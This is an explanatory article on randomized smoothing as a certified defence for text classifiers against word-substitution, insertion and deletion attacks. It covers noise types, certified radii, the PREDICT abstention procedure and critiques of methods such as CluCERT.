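# Randomized smoothing for text classifiers: sampling, voting and the confidence of the result

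## What it means to smooth a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort news by topic or reviews by tone. In randomized smoothing, the user makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the program label each copy, and takes the label with the most votes. With the right kind of random alteration, the user can also prove that no change to the text below a certain size can alter the winning label. In practice, the program labels only a sample of the possible copies, so the label and the proof hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty.

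### How little it takes to flip a label

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, report that a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, correctly labelled "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" positive. Replacing "spend" with "expend" changed the label to negative, as did typing a zero for the "o" in "worthwhile", though a human reader would hardly notice either change.

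Researchers call such doctored inputs adversarial examples, and programs can search for them automatically. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran one of these programs against a BERT classifier of film reviews, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%.

Language models newer than BERT share this weakness. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes large language models as still open to synonym swaps. Its example, which is an illustration and not a measurement, changes an airline's response to delayed flights from "thoughtful" to "polite". *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes language models as vulnerable to edits of characters, words and tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) measured the effect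 of synonyms on classifiers that sort medical papers by type of study. Performance dropped as the share of terms replaced rose from 30% to 50% to 100%. The classifiers showed little sensitivity at 30%, but replacing a fixed share of terms is probably a gentler test than an attack that searches for the one swap that works.

Training a classifier on known attacks helps against those attacks but often fails against new ones. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recall in *RS-Del* that new attacks defeated six of the nine defence papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, months before the conference opened. Testing every variant of a text is also impractical, because a text with five interchangeable words at each of 40 positions has 5^40 variants, about 9 × 10^27.

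### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Smoothing starts from an ordinary text classifier, called the base classifier and written f. To this the user adds a noise distribution, a fixed rule for drawing random copies of a text. The rule might swap words, blank them out or delete them. Write Z for a random copy of the text x. The vote probability of a label c is the chance that f gives Z that label:

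p_c(x) = P( f(Z) = c )

The smoothed classifier, written g, returns the label with the highest vote probability:

g(x) = the label c for which p_c(x) is largest

If two labels tie for first place, the definition does not specify g(x). The definition also does not depend on how f works internally, so f can be a small network or a commercial model accessed through an interface, as long as it accepts a text and returns a label.

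The example used throughout is a news item of 40 words and a base classifier f that knows four topics (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech). To draw a copy from the noise distribution, the user picks 4 of the 40 positions, with every set of four equally likely, keeps the words there and replaces the other 36 with a blank marker. The user draws 5,000 copies and runs f on each. The counts below are invented.

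| Label | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 4,600 | 92.0% |
| Sci/Tech | 300 | 6.0% |
| World | 70 | 1.4% |
| Sports | 30 | 0.6% |

The set-up follows AG News, a standard collection of short news items in these four topics. Its texts average 37.8 words, according to *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024). Masking 90% of the words leaves about four in an average text, which might be too few for an ordinary classifier. Zeng and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on masked text. *MaskPure* (2024) lists 91.1% accuracy for their method on AG News with 90% of the words masked, against 96.2% with 40% masked, so four words are apparently often enough to identify the topic.

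### The fixed label and the sampled vote

It is easy to read the table and conclude that g labels the item Business. The table does not quite establish that.

The text, the base classifier and the noise distribution together determine both g(x) and the vote probability of Business. There are 91,390 ways to choose which 4 of the 40 positions to mask, and the vote probability is the fraction of the resulting copies that f labels Business. The 5,000 sampled copies cover at most 5.5% of them, so the vote share, 4,600 out of 5,000, is an estimate of the vote probability and will differ a little from it. A second run with fresh random copies might give 4,587 or 4,611 Business votes, but the vote probability would be the same.

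In this small case, a user could find g(x) exactly by running f on all 91,390 copies, about eighteen times as many runs as the sample requires. This quickly becomes impractical. A 200-word review with 20 words kept has roughly 1.6 × 10^27 masked copies. If the noise instead deletes or keeps each word independently, even the 40-word item has 2^40 possible outcomes, about a trillion. When f is a neural network, nobody can compute the vote probabilities exactly, and so nobody can evaluate g exactly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treat this as the method's one major drawback.

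Every statement of confidence in randomized smoothing is about this gap between g and its sampled estimate. The user fixes in advance a failure probability α, the largest acceptable chance that the random sampling leads to a false statement. The confidence level is 1 − α. For example, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns a label, or abstains if the votes do not settle which label leads. It returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001 in most of their experiments, while Huang and colleagues use 0.05, or 95% confidence, in CERT-ED.

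The confidence level accounts only for the randomness in drawing copies of the text. A confidence of 99.9% in the label Business means that the procedure reports the wrong label for the smoothed classifier g in at most one run in a thousand. It is not the probability that the news item is about business, because g itself can be wrong.

### From pixels to words

The method came from image recognition. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) borrowed a tool from database privacy that adds random noise so that altering one record can shift the distribution of a computation's results only slightly. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If noise hides the influence of any few pixels, an attacker who alters a few pixels can move the classifier's average scores only slightly. Cohen and colleagues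 dropped the privacy analysis, named the technique randomized smoothing, and proved the largest guarantee that the vote probabilities alone can support under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

Gaussian noise suits images because a pixel is already a number. A brightness of 120 can become 120.3 and still be a brightness, but no word is "spend" plus 0.3. Numbering the vocabulary does not help, because the numbers are only labels, and neighbouring words in an alphabetical list need not be similar in meaning. Huang and colleagues make the same point in RS-Del about computer files, which are strings of byte symbols, and call adding fractions to such symbols a type mismatch.

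One way around the problem is to add the noise to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words internally. But an attacker edits words, and Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that proofs obtained this way cover small shifts in those numbers and typically fail to cover word edits of any size.

Text therefore needed different kinds of noise. In SAFER, Ye and colleagues randomly replaced words with related words. In 2021, Zeng and colleagues introduced RanMASK, which masks words at random and is adapted from a method that blanks out pixels. RS-Del followed in 2023 with random deletion for sequences of symbols in general, and was tested on malware detection. It needed on the order of a thousand runs of the base classifier to certify a file against edits of up to 128 bytes, whereas checking every edited file would have taken more than 10^308 runs.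 A year later, CERT-ED applied random deletion to text classification with more than two labels. AdaptDel made the deletion rate depend on the length of the text.

Later, Wang and colleagues applied smoothing to large language models, filling the masked positions with synonyms. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) handle a text and an image together in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They show that separate guarantees for the text and the image do not in general imply a guarantee for the pair.

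### Measuring a change, and what a certificate covers

A guarantee that small changes to a text cannot alter its label needs a definition of "small". The simplest measure for texts of equal length is Hamming distance, the number of word positions at which they differ. Replacing "spend" with "expend" gives a Hamming distance of 1. Putting a zero in "worthwhile" also gives a distance of 1, because a misspelt word counts as one change however many of its letters are wrong.

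Hamming distance is defined only between texts of equal length, so it can't measure an attack that adds a word. "A very worthwhile way to spend two hours" has eight words, while the original has seven. Edit distance handles this case because it counts the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, which here is 1. The two distances can differ widely even when the lengths are equal. Dropping the "A" from the original sentence and adding "flat" at the end changes the word in all seven positions, but the edit distance is only 2. The choice of distance matters in practice because a single inserted word voids any guarantee that covers only substitutions, as Huang and colleagues observe in CERT-ED.

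Once a distance is chosen, the certified radius of a text is the number of word changes within which the smoothed classifier g is proved to keep the same label. A radius of r means that g(x′) = g(x) for every text x′ within distance r of x. The proof applies only to g, so the base classifier's label may still change as easily as before. The radius is also a conservative bound, and g's label may well survive more changes than it covers. CERT-ED, by Huang and colleagues, gives the example of a spam message into which an attack program inserted two words to get it past an unprotected classifier. The smoothed classifier had a certified radius of 3 in edit distance for this message. The two insertions fall within that radius, so, at the stated confidence, g still labels the altered version and every other version within three edits as "Spam".

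A certified radius applies to a single text. To evaluate a classifier as a whole, researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test texts that receive the correct label and are certified at a stated radius. This share never increases as the radius grows. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy because each certificate comes from sampling and may be wrong with probability up to α.

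Certified accuracies are comparable only when they cover the same permitted changes. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the AG News texts against any change to five words, and more than half of a set of short film-review sentences against any change to two. Ye and colleagues reached 87.35% on longer film reviews. Their attacker may change any number of words, but every replacement must come from a synonym table that the defender knows beforehand, so neither result implies the other.

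Certified accuracy counts correct labels, but a certificate can also hold for a wrong one. Ye and colleagues call a classifier certified robust on a text only if its label is also the true one. Huang and colleagues, in RS-Del, define a certificate as a guarantee that the prediction stays constant, which is the sense used from here on. Suppose the 40-word item reports a chip maker's new processor, and its true topic is Sci/Tech. If g labels it Business with a certified radius of 2, the certificate is valid, and it guarantees that changing any two words will leave the wrong label in place.

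A less obvious problem is that a valid certificate can guarantee a wrong label, because both distances count word changes regardless of meaning. Huang and colleagues concede in AdaptDel that edit distance is only a surrogate for attacks that preserve meaning. Changing one word of the opening example gives "A worthless way to spend two hours". If the smoothed classifier labels the original positive with a certified radius of 1 against arbitrary substitutions, it must also label this version positive.

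## How random versions of a text are drawn

A noise distribution must alter the text enough that changing a few words of the original makes little difference to the copies a user is likely to draw, but not so much that the base classifier f mislabels most copies. The type of noise also determines which attacks a certificate can cover. The seven-word review from the opening, "A worthwhile way to spend two hours", is short enough to show one copy drawn with each type.

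### Swapping words for their neighbours

In SAFER, Ye and colleagues replace every word independently of the others. Each word w has a perturbation set P(w), a list of related words that includes w itself, and the user picks one member of the list with equal chances. For a text of h words x_1, …, x_h, the probability of drawing the copy z_1, …, z_h is

P(Z = z) = 1/|P(x_1)| × 1/|P(x_2)| × … × 1/|P(x_h)|

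if every z_i belongs to P(x_i), and zero otherwise. Here |P(w)| is the number of words in the set. Suppose that "worthwhile" has the set {worthwhile, valuable, useful, rewarding}, that "spend" has {spend, devote, pass}, and that the other five words have no neighbours. One possible copy is "A rewarding way to devote two hours". Its probability is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, the same as for each of the other eleven copies, one of which is the original sentence.

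Real perturbation sets are much larger. Ye and colleagues build them from GloVe, a published table of word embeddings, after adjusting it so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. They treat two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical directions, is at least 0.8. They follow chains of synonyms from each word and keep the K most similar words they reach, or all of them if there are fewer. K is 100 by default, so a word with a full set stays unchanged in one copy in a hundred, while a word without synonyms never changes.

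The attacker works from a shorter list, the synonym set, which holds only the direct synonyms of a word. There are two lists because the guarantee depends on comparing copies of the original text with copies of the attacked one. If an attacker changes "spend" to "expend", the user unknowingly draws replacements from the perturbation set for "expend" instead. The more words the two perturbation sets share, the less the swap can change the votes, and large sets tend to share more. When the chains from "spend" reach fewer than K words, "expend" has the same perturbation set, and the swap has no effect on the noise distribution. A misspelling such as "w0rthwhile" is in neither list. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a marker for unknown words to every synonym set, though they call this a naive fix.

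Giving every candidate an equal chance is crude, because some are much closer to the original word than others. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) ranks the s candidates for each word by similarity and gives a candidate j steps from the original a probability proportional to e^(−εj), with ε = 5/s. Each step down the ranking therefore lowers the probability by the same factor. In the paper's example, "excellent" is one step from "good" and "admirable" is four steps away, so with ε = 1, "excellent" is about 20 times as likely to replace "good" as "admirable" is. With 100 candidates, ε is 0.05 and a word stays unchanged in about 4.9% of copies, compared with 1% under SAFER's equal chances.

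The gain from this refinement looks modest. With a BERT classifier and low noise, certified accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.6% on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, and from 92.0% to 92.8% on AG News. Zhang and colleagues certified 500 texts per collection, so the improvement on AG News amounts to four texts. Their results also contradict their claim that the method is more accurate than its rivals in all settings. On IMDB with high noise, for example, the smoothing method CISS reached 84.0%, while theirs reached 78.8%.

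The probabilities can also depend on the classifier. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, start from all the sentences an attacker could produce with at most L synonym swaps, and favour those that the classifier scores much like the original. Their method, WordDP, uses the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of database privacy. The probability of drawing a candidate z is proportional to

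exp( ε u(z) / 2Δ ), where u(z) = exp( −‖F(z) − F(x)‖ )

F(x) is the list of scores the classifier gives each label, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists, which Wang and colleagues take to lie between 0 and 1. Δ is the largest possible difference in u, which is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The setting ε controls how strongly the draw favours candidates with similar scores. At ε = 1 the preference is slight, since the most favoured candidate is at most e^(1/2), or about 1.65, times as likely to be drawn as the least favoured. Raising ε strengthens the preference but makes the condition for a certificate harder to meet.

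Drawing from this distribution exactly would require running the classifier on every candidate, which sampling is supposed to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore draw n candidates with equal probability, run the classifier on those and on the original (n + 1 runs in total), and weight each candidate's scores by the formula. They report that WordDP is more than 30 times faster than the leading certified method of the time. The result is a weighted average of scores rather than a count of votes, so an error bound designed for vote shares does not directly apply.

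### Blanking and deleting words

Masking needs no list of related words. In RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues fix a masking rate ρ. A text of h words keeps k of them, where k is h − ρh rounded to a whole number. The user chooses the k positions without replacement, so every set of k positions has the same probability:

P(a given set of k kept positions) = 1 / C(h, k)

C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of h. Keeping three words of the seven-word review gives 35 possible sets of positions, and the copy "A □ way □ □ two □" has probability 1/35.

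The choice of masked positions does not depend on the words. If an attacker changes a word and the mask hides it, the masked copy is identical to the one the original text would have given under the same mask. This holds whether the replacement is a synonym, an unrelated word or a misspelling, so masking can support guarantees against substitutions of any kind.

In the 40-word news item with four words kept, each word survives in 10% of the copies, and any two given words survive together in only 0.8%. Zeng and colleagues argue that an attacker who has changed several words will rarely get all of them into one copy, and that the few that remain are often not enough to mislead f. The image method they adapted required the stricter condition that most copies contain none of the altered pixels. Their method also suits BERT and its successor RoBERTa, because both models were trained to fill in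 blanks and the same blank marker can stand in for a masked word.

Deletion removes words without leaving a marker. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues drop each word independently with probability p_del and close the gaps. For a text of h words,

P(a given set of k words survives) = (1 − p_del)^k × p_del^(h − k)

With p_del = 0.8, the review yields the copy "worthwhile hours" with probability 0.2² × 0.8⁵, or 1.3%. It yields an empty copy 21% of the time. If a text repeats a word, several patterns of deletion can produce the same copy, and the probability of that copy is the sum of their probabilities.

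The number of remaining words now varies from copy to copy. At p_del = 0.9, copies of the 40-word item keep four words on average, but only about a fifth keep exactly four, and 1.5% are empty.

Deletion is useful against inserted words because it closes the gaps left by the words it removes. If an attacker changes the review to "A very worthwhile way to spend two hours", any copy with "very" deleted could also have been drawn from the original. A masked copy of the longer text could never match a masked copy of the original, because it would have eight positions instead of seven. Deletion can therefore support certificates in edit distance, while masking supports them only in Hamming distance.

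Huang and colleagues compared the two on five collections, using RoBERTa as the base classifier and noise rates of 80% to 95%. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test texts.

| Collection | Average words | No smoothing | Masking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 37.8 | 94.84% | 93.91% | 93.33% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231.2 | 93.47% | 86.87% | 88.26% |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228.2 | 98.02% | 97.65% | 97.81% |
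| LUN (unreliable news) | 269.9 | 99.16% | 97.91% | 98.28% |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 384.8 | 94.22% | 90.10% | 92.07% |

Masking performs better only on the short news items. Huang and colleagues suggest that the length of a short text carries some information, which masking preserves, and that the many blank markers in a long text may confuse the classifier. They did not test either explanation separately, though both are plausible.

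### Noise on word order and embeddings

An attacker can also reorder the words in a text. To defend against this, Zhang and colleagues randomly divide the word positions into groups of equal size and shuffle the words within each group. If one group covers the whole text, all 5,040 orders of the seven-word review are equally likely. One possible copy is "hours way A two spend worthwhile to".

A classifier seems to judge the tone of a long review almost as well when the words are shuffled. For BERT on IMDB, certified accuracy was 92.2% when words were shuffled within groups that each covered a quarter of the text, and 91.8% when the whole text was one group. The unsmoothed classifier's accuracy was 91.52%. The certified figures come from only 500 reviews, so their small lead over the unsmoothed classifier probably means nothing.

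To handle inserted words, Zhang and colleagues shuffle the whole text and add Gaussian noise to every number in its word embeddings. To handle deleted words, they shuffle the text and set each word's embedding to zero with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A copy drawn with Gaussian noise is a table of numbers, with 768 for each position for BERT. Its rows no longer correspond to words, so it cannot be written out as a sentence. This makes the method less general, because f must accept embeddings as input. A user who can only send text to a commercial model cannot draw such copies.

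It is also hard to tell which word changes the resulting guarantee covers. For insertions in Text-CRS, Zhang and colleagues measure the permitted change by how far both positions and embeddings have moved, and one inserted word can shift every word after it. Huang and colleagues calculate in CERT-ED that Text-CRS's certified radius, translated into edit distance, is zero for any text of more than two words.

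Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add the Gaussian noise deeper inside the model, to the output of its hidden layers, with a fresh draw on every run. They then mask, or blank out, words that an attacker is likely to have altered. To find these, they rank words by the gradient of the model's error, which measures how much the error changes when a word's embedding changes slightly. During training they mask the M highest-ranked words. When the first round of votes on a new text is indecisive, they mask M words drawn at random from a longer list of high-ranked words and take a second vote.

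This works well against known attacks. On IMDB, an ordinary BERT classifier had an average accuracy of 11.3% against three attack programs. Adding noise in the hidden layers raised this to 50.1%, and adding masking as well raised it to 65.1%, compared with 31.0% for SAFER. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 92.2%, slightly better than the 90.6% of ordinary BERT. But resistance to these three programs does not guarantee resistance to other attacks, and the certified radius that Moon and colleagues prove for the noise layers covers shifts in embeddings rather than word changes.

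### Training the base classifier on noisy copies

A base classifier trained only on complete texts often labels masked copies poorly. It may be unable to classify "A □ way □ □ two □" sensibly, and it may give most copies the same arbitrary label. That label would then win the vote by a large margin, but the margin would not be evidence that the label is correct.

For this reason, Ye, Zeng, Huang and their colleagues all train f on the same type of noise used in the vote. At each training step, the developer draws a random copy of each text in a labelled batch, keeps the original labels and adjusts f to predict them from the copies. Ye and colleagues adjust only the top layer when they use BERT. Some copies lose every word that justifies their label, so f also learns which label to predict when a copy contains no evidence of the right one.

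Heavy noise can make even this kind of training fail. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.5 and got an accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing between two labels. When they trained first with a standard deviation of 0.1 and then moved to the stronger noise, accuracy rose to 84%. Light noise sometimes improves accuracy on unaltered texts. Zeng and colleagues found that masking 30% of the words on IMDB improved accuracy by 1.5% over ordinary RoBERTa.

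The proofs hold for any classifier f, however well it was trained. Training raises the vote probability of the correct label, so a user can certify more texts.

### How much noise a text can take

Ye and colleagues varied the size K of the perturbation sets on IMDB, using a small convolutional network as the base classifier. The attacker could swap any number of words for synonyms.

| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy | Gap |
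|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

At K = 20 the smoothed classifier is accurate, but the perturbation sets of neighbouring words overlap too little to certify many reviews. At K = 1,000 almost every review it labels correctly is also certified, but it mislabels a third of the reviews, presumably because the replacements have drifted too far from the original words. Certified accuracy is highest at K = 100, where it is more than 15 points higher than at K = 20, while ordinary accuracy is less than half a point lower.

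The amount of noise a classifier can tolerate depends heavily on the task. Zeng and colleagues varied the masking rate on AG News and on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, with RoBERTa as the base classifier and 1,000 test texts from each. The median radius is the largest number of word changes against which they certified at least half of the texts. Their radii depend on a disputed approximation, so the trend in these columns is more reliable than the exact numbers.

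| Words masked | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Raising the masking rate from 40% to 90% lowers accuracy on AG News by about five points. With 90% masking on SST-2, the classifier does no better than chance, and Zeng and colleagues report that they could not train a usable base classifier at that rate or above. On AG News, raising the rate further to 95% lowers accuracy to 85.8% without increasing the median radius, which stays at 5.

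Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of words that indicate the label. The tone of a sentence may depend on one or two words, whereas a news item usually contains many words that suggest its topic. If ten words of the 40-word item point to business, at least one of them survives in 70% of the copies with four words kept. If only one word did, it would survive in 10%. At 90% masking the seven-word review keeps one word, so only one copy in seven contains "worthwhile". For the other six, f has to guess, and it is likely to make the same guess each time, so these copies can outvote the one that contains "worthwhile".

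Deletion can also reverse the evidence for a label, not just remove it. CERT-ED, by Huang and colleagues, gives the word "not" as an example. If "not worthwhile" loses its first word, the copy supports the opposite label.

Sentiment is probably only part of the reason for the sharp drop in accuracy on SST-2, because text length also matters. IMDB is also a sentiment task, yet in Huang and colleagues' comparison accuracy was still 86.87% with 90% of the words masked. An average IMDB review has 231 words, so about 23 remain, and a reviewer who dislikes a film usually says so more than once. SST-2 texts are short and contain few words that reveal the sentiment, which seems to be why accuracy fell so much. Classifiers will therefore probably tolerate less noise on short texts, whatever the task.

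Choosing the masked words less randomly could save some accuracy. On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues also tried masking words more often when a language model gave them a low probability in their context, since an attacker's replacements are often odd choices. At a masking rate of 30%, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 23.4% against an attack program that substitutes synonyms, and from 27.5% to 41.7% against one that misspells words. They used these masks only in tests against attacks. The proof for RanMASK requires the original and the attacked text to have the same distribution of masks, which isn't the case when the masks depend on the words.

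### Copies repaired or filtered by a language model

A user who accesses a large language model through a commercial interface may be unable to retrain it on noise. The alternative is to repair each copy so that the model receives something closer to ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues write in CluCERT that SelfDenoise, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a large language model to fill in the blanks of each masked copy before the copy is classified. The model might turn "A □ way □ □ two □" into "A good way to spend two days". Wang and colleagues object that the method doesn't check whether the new words fit the original meaning, and that calling a language model for every copy takes a lot of computation.

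CluCERT replaces this step with a longer procedure:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the user keeps only the highest-ranked ones, up to a fixed number.
2. The user masks a random selection of the remaining words, as in RanMASK.
3. A program fills each blank with a word similar in meaning to the hidden one, from the dictionary database WordNet, from neighbouring embeddings or from specialist word lists.
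4. The user discards copies whose similarity to the original falls below a threshold.
5. A clustering program groups the remaining copies by their embeddings, and the user keeps only the largest group.
6. The base classifier labels the copies in that group, and the most frequent label wins.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the long-superseded ChatGPT-3.5, using 1,000 copies of each text. They tested the rival methods on the same shortened texts. The table shows the average certified radius in words.

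| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The CluCERT paper also reports that SelfDenoise took about 6.8 times as long to draw 1,000 copies. With the open model Vicuna as the base classifier, one attack program succeeded on 29.8% of AG News texts under CluCERT and 47.1% under RanMASK. The clustering step contributes rather little to the radii. On AG News, it accounts for 0.13 of the 0.73 words by which CluCERT's radius exceeds RanMASK's.

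These radii are valid only if the votes come from independent draws from a fixed noise distribution, and if the proof accounts for everything that distribution depends on. SelfDenoise, as described, can meet both conditions. A language model that receives only the masked copy can count as part of the base classifier f, which then fills the blanks and labels the result. The noise is then plain masking, so the theory for plain masking applies. It still applies if the language model fills blanks at random, as long as it fills each copy independently.

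CluCERT's fillings are different because a program has to look at a hidden word to find a synonym for it. In their proof, Wang and colleagues assume that if the mask hides every altered word, the original and the attacked text produce the same copy. This is true when the hidden words are left blank, but it may not hold when they are replaced with synonyms, since a program might replace a hidden "thoughtful" with "considerate" and a hidden "polite" with "courteous". Ye and colleagues faced the same problem in SAFER, so they had to measure how far the perturbation sets overlap. Wang and colleagues include no term for this overlap in their proof, and they treat the filling as fixed once the mask is chosen.

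Discarding every copy below a fixed similarity threshold leaves independent draws from a narrower distribution, so a user can still estimate vote probabilities under that distribution in the usual way. However, the threshold harms the guarantee, because copies are compared with the text that the user received, and an attack changes both that text and the set of copies that pass.

Clustering is a more serious problem, because whether a copy's vote counts then depends on which other copies the user happened to draw. Suppose 51% of a text's possible copies form one tight group, which f labels Business, and the other 49% form a second, which f labels Sci/Tech. A sample of 1,000 copies would split about 510 to 490, which is too close to call. Keeping only the largest group turns this into 510 votes to none. In about a quarter of all runs, the Sci/Tech group would be larger and the vote would be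 unanimous for Sci/Tech. In both cases, a confidence interval that assumes independent draws would imply near certainty.

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that clustering increases the certified radius. They assume that clustering raises the vote probability of the leading label and lowers that of every other label, which is the effect that needs to be shown. Even with that assumption, the conclusion is too strong, because the increase they derive is rounded down to a whole number of words and so can be zero.

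Wang and colleagues compute the radius for the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full one. A single edit could change the language model's ranking and so replace several of the words kept in the shortened text. A radius of 3 for the shortened text therefore does not guarantee that the label stays the same after three changes to the original.

A user could make the votes independent again by drawing two batches of copies. The user would use the first batch to fix the boundary of the largest group, then count only the copies in the second batch that fall inside that boundary. The vote share among these copies would be a valid estimate for the distribution the boundary defines. An attacked text would still get its own boundary, so a certified radius would need a new proof.

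## How the votes become a label, and when to abstain

After a user runs the base classifier f on a sample of copies, the obvious label to report is the one with the most votes. This is a plurality vote, so the leading label doesn't need more than half of the votes. Likewise, g(x) can be a label that f gives to only 40% of the possible copies.

The label with the most votes in the sample may not be g's label. Suppose a second news item has vote probabilities of 40% for Business, 38% for Sci/Tech, 12% for World and 10% for Sports. Its label under g is Business, but in a sample of 100 copies Sci/Tech gets more votes than Business about 39% of the time. With 1,000 copies this happens about 23% of the time, and with 10,000 copies about 1%.

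A user who sees only the sample cannot tell whether it is misleading, but a narrow lead is a reason for caution. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, PREDICT, therefore returns the leading label only if its lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and otherwise abstains.

### The PREDICT procedure

Cohen and colleagues wrote PREDICT for images, but it works the same way for text. The user chooses the number of copies n and the failure probability α in advance, and then follows these steps:

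1. Draw n random copies of the text and run f on each.
2. Count the votes for every label.
3. Take the two labels with the most votes, and call their counts n_A and n_B.
4. Compute the p-value of a two-sided binomial test of n_A out of n_A + n_B against one half.
5. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading label. Otherwise, abstain.

The test in step 4 compares the votes for the top two labels with tosses of a fair coin. Write m for n_A + n_B. The p-value is the chance that m tosses would split at least as unevenly as the votes did, in either direction. When n_A is larger than n_B, it is

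p = 2 × [ C(m, n_A) + C(m, n_A + 1) + … + C(m, m) ] / 2^m

Suppose 100 votes split 58, 30 and 12. The test ignores the 12 votes for the third label and compares 58 with 30. A fair coin tossed 88 times gives a split at least that uneven with a probability of roughly 0.004. PREDICT therefore returns the leading label at α = 0.05 and abstains at α = 0.001. To return a label at the stricter level, it would need the same 88 votes to split at least 60 to 28.

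For a quick check by hand, the lead n_A − n_B must exceed about 2 × √m at α = 0.05 and about 3.3 × √m at α = 0.001. Here the lead is 28, which exceeds the first threshold (about 18) but not the second (about 31).

The outcome also depends on how the other votes are split. If the other 42 votes had all gone to one rival, the p-value would be 0.13, and PREDICT would abstain even at α = 0.05. If they had split 22 and 20 between two rivals, the p-value would be below 0.0001, and PREDICT would return the label at either level.

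In the running example, Business has 4,600 votes and Sci/Tech has 300. The p-value is below 10^(−900), so PREDICT returns Business at any α a user might choose.

### Why the same votes can choose the labels and test them

PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α. This guarantee doesn't limit how often it abstains.

The guarantee does not obviously hold, because the user chooses which two labels to compare and then compares them using the same votes. In a noisy vote, the leading label has often gained votes by chance, and its vote share then overstates its vote probability. Statisticians normally require stronger evidence when the data were used to choose one comparison out of many.

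A simple argument covers part of the problem. Suppose g's label is Business. PREDICT can return Sci/Tech only if Sci/Tech gets the most votes and passes the test against the runner-up. Business has no more votes than the runner-up, so Sci/Tech would also pass the test against Business. The chance of this is at most α/2, because Sci/Tech has a lower vote probability than Business and only one of the test's two directions favours Sci/Tech. The same bound applies to each of the three wrong topics, so the chance that PREDICT returns any of them is at most 1.5α.

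This total grows with the number of labels. ImageNet, the photo collection that Cohen and colleagues used, has 1,000 categories, so with α = 0.001 the 999 wrong labels would give a bound of almost 50%, which is too high to be useful.

Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove a bound that does not grow in this way. They consider the chance of passing the test given that a particular wrong label has won the vote. If this chance is at most α for every wrong label, then the overall chance of returning a wrong label is also at most α, because only one label wins in any sample. Their proof has four steps:

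1. Suppose label 1 has won. The user wants to rule out that some rival has a vote probability at least as high. This means ruling out every rival, so the rival with the largest p-value decides the outcome.
2. Take one rival, and hold fixed both the total number of votes it shares with label 1 and the counts of all other labels. If the two labels have equal vote probabilities, their shared votes behave like tosses of a fair coin. The p-value must allow for the fact that label 1 won, so it compares the result only with outcomes in which label 1 wins.
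3. The runner-up always gives the largest p-value, so the user can ignore the other rivals.
4. Against the runner-up, label 1 wins in exactly half of the coin-toss distribution, by symmetry. Restricting the comparison to that half means dividing the one-sided p-value by one half. The result is the ordinary two-sided p-value.

The doubling in the last step is the only correction needed for letting the votes choose the winner, and it is the same for two labels as for 1,000. In the split of 58, 30 and 12, the leader's p-value is about 0.004 against the runner-up and about 0.00000002 against the third label, so also testing the third label would not change the result.

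Hung and Fithian illustrate the method with a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans. Donald Trump led with about 276 votes, Ted Cruz had about 214, and the rest went to other candidates or to "Don't know". A binomial test on the 490 votes for Trump and Cruz gives a p-value of 0.006. Trump's lead was therefore significant at the 0.05 level, regardless of the number of other candidates. PREDICT at α = 0.001 would have abstained, because the p-value is above 0.001.

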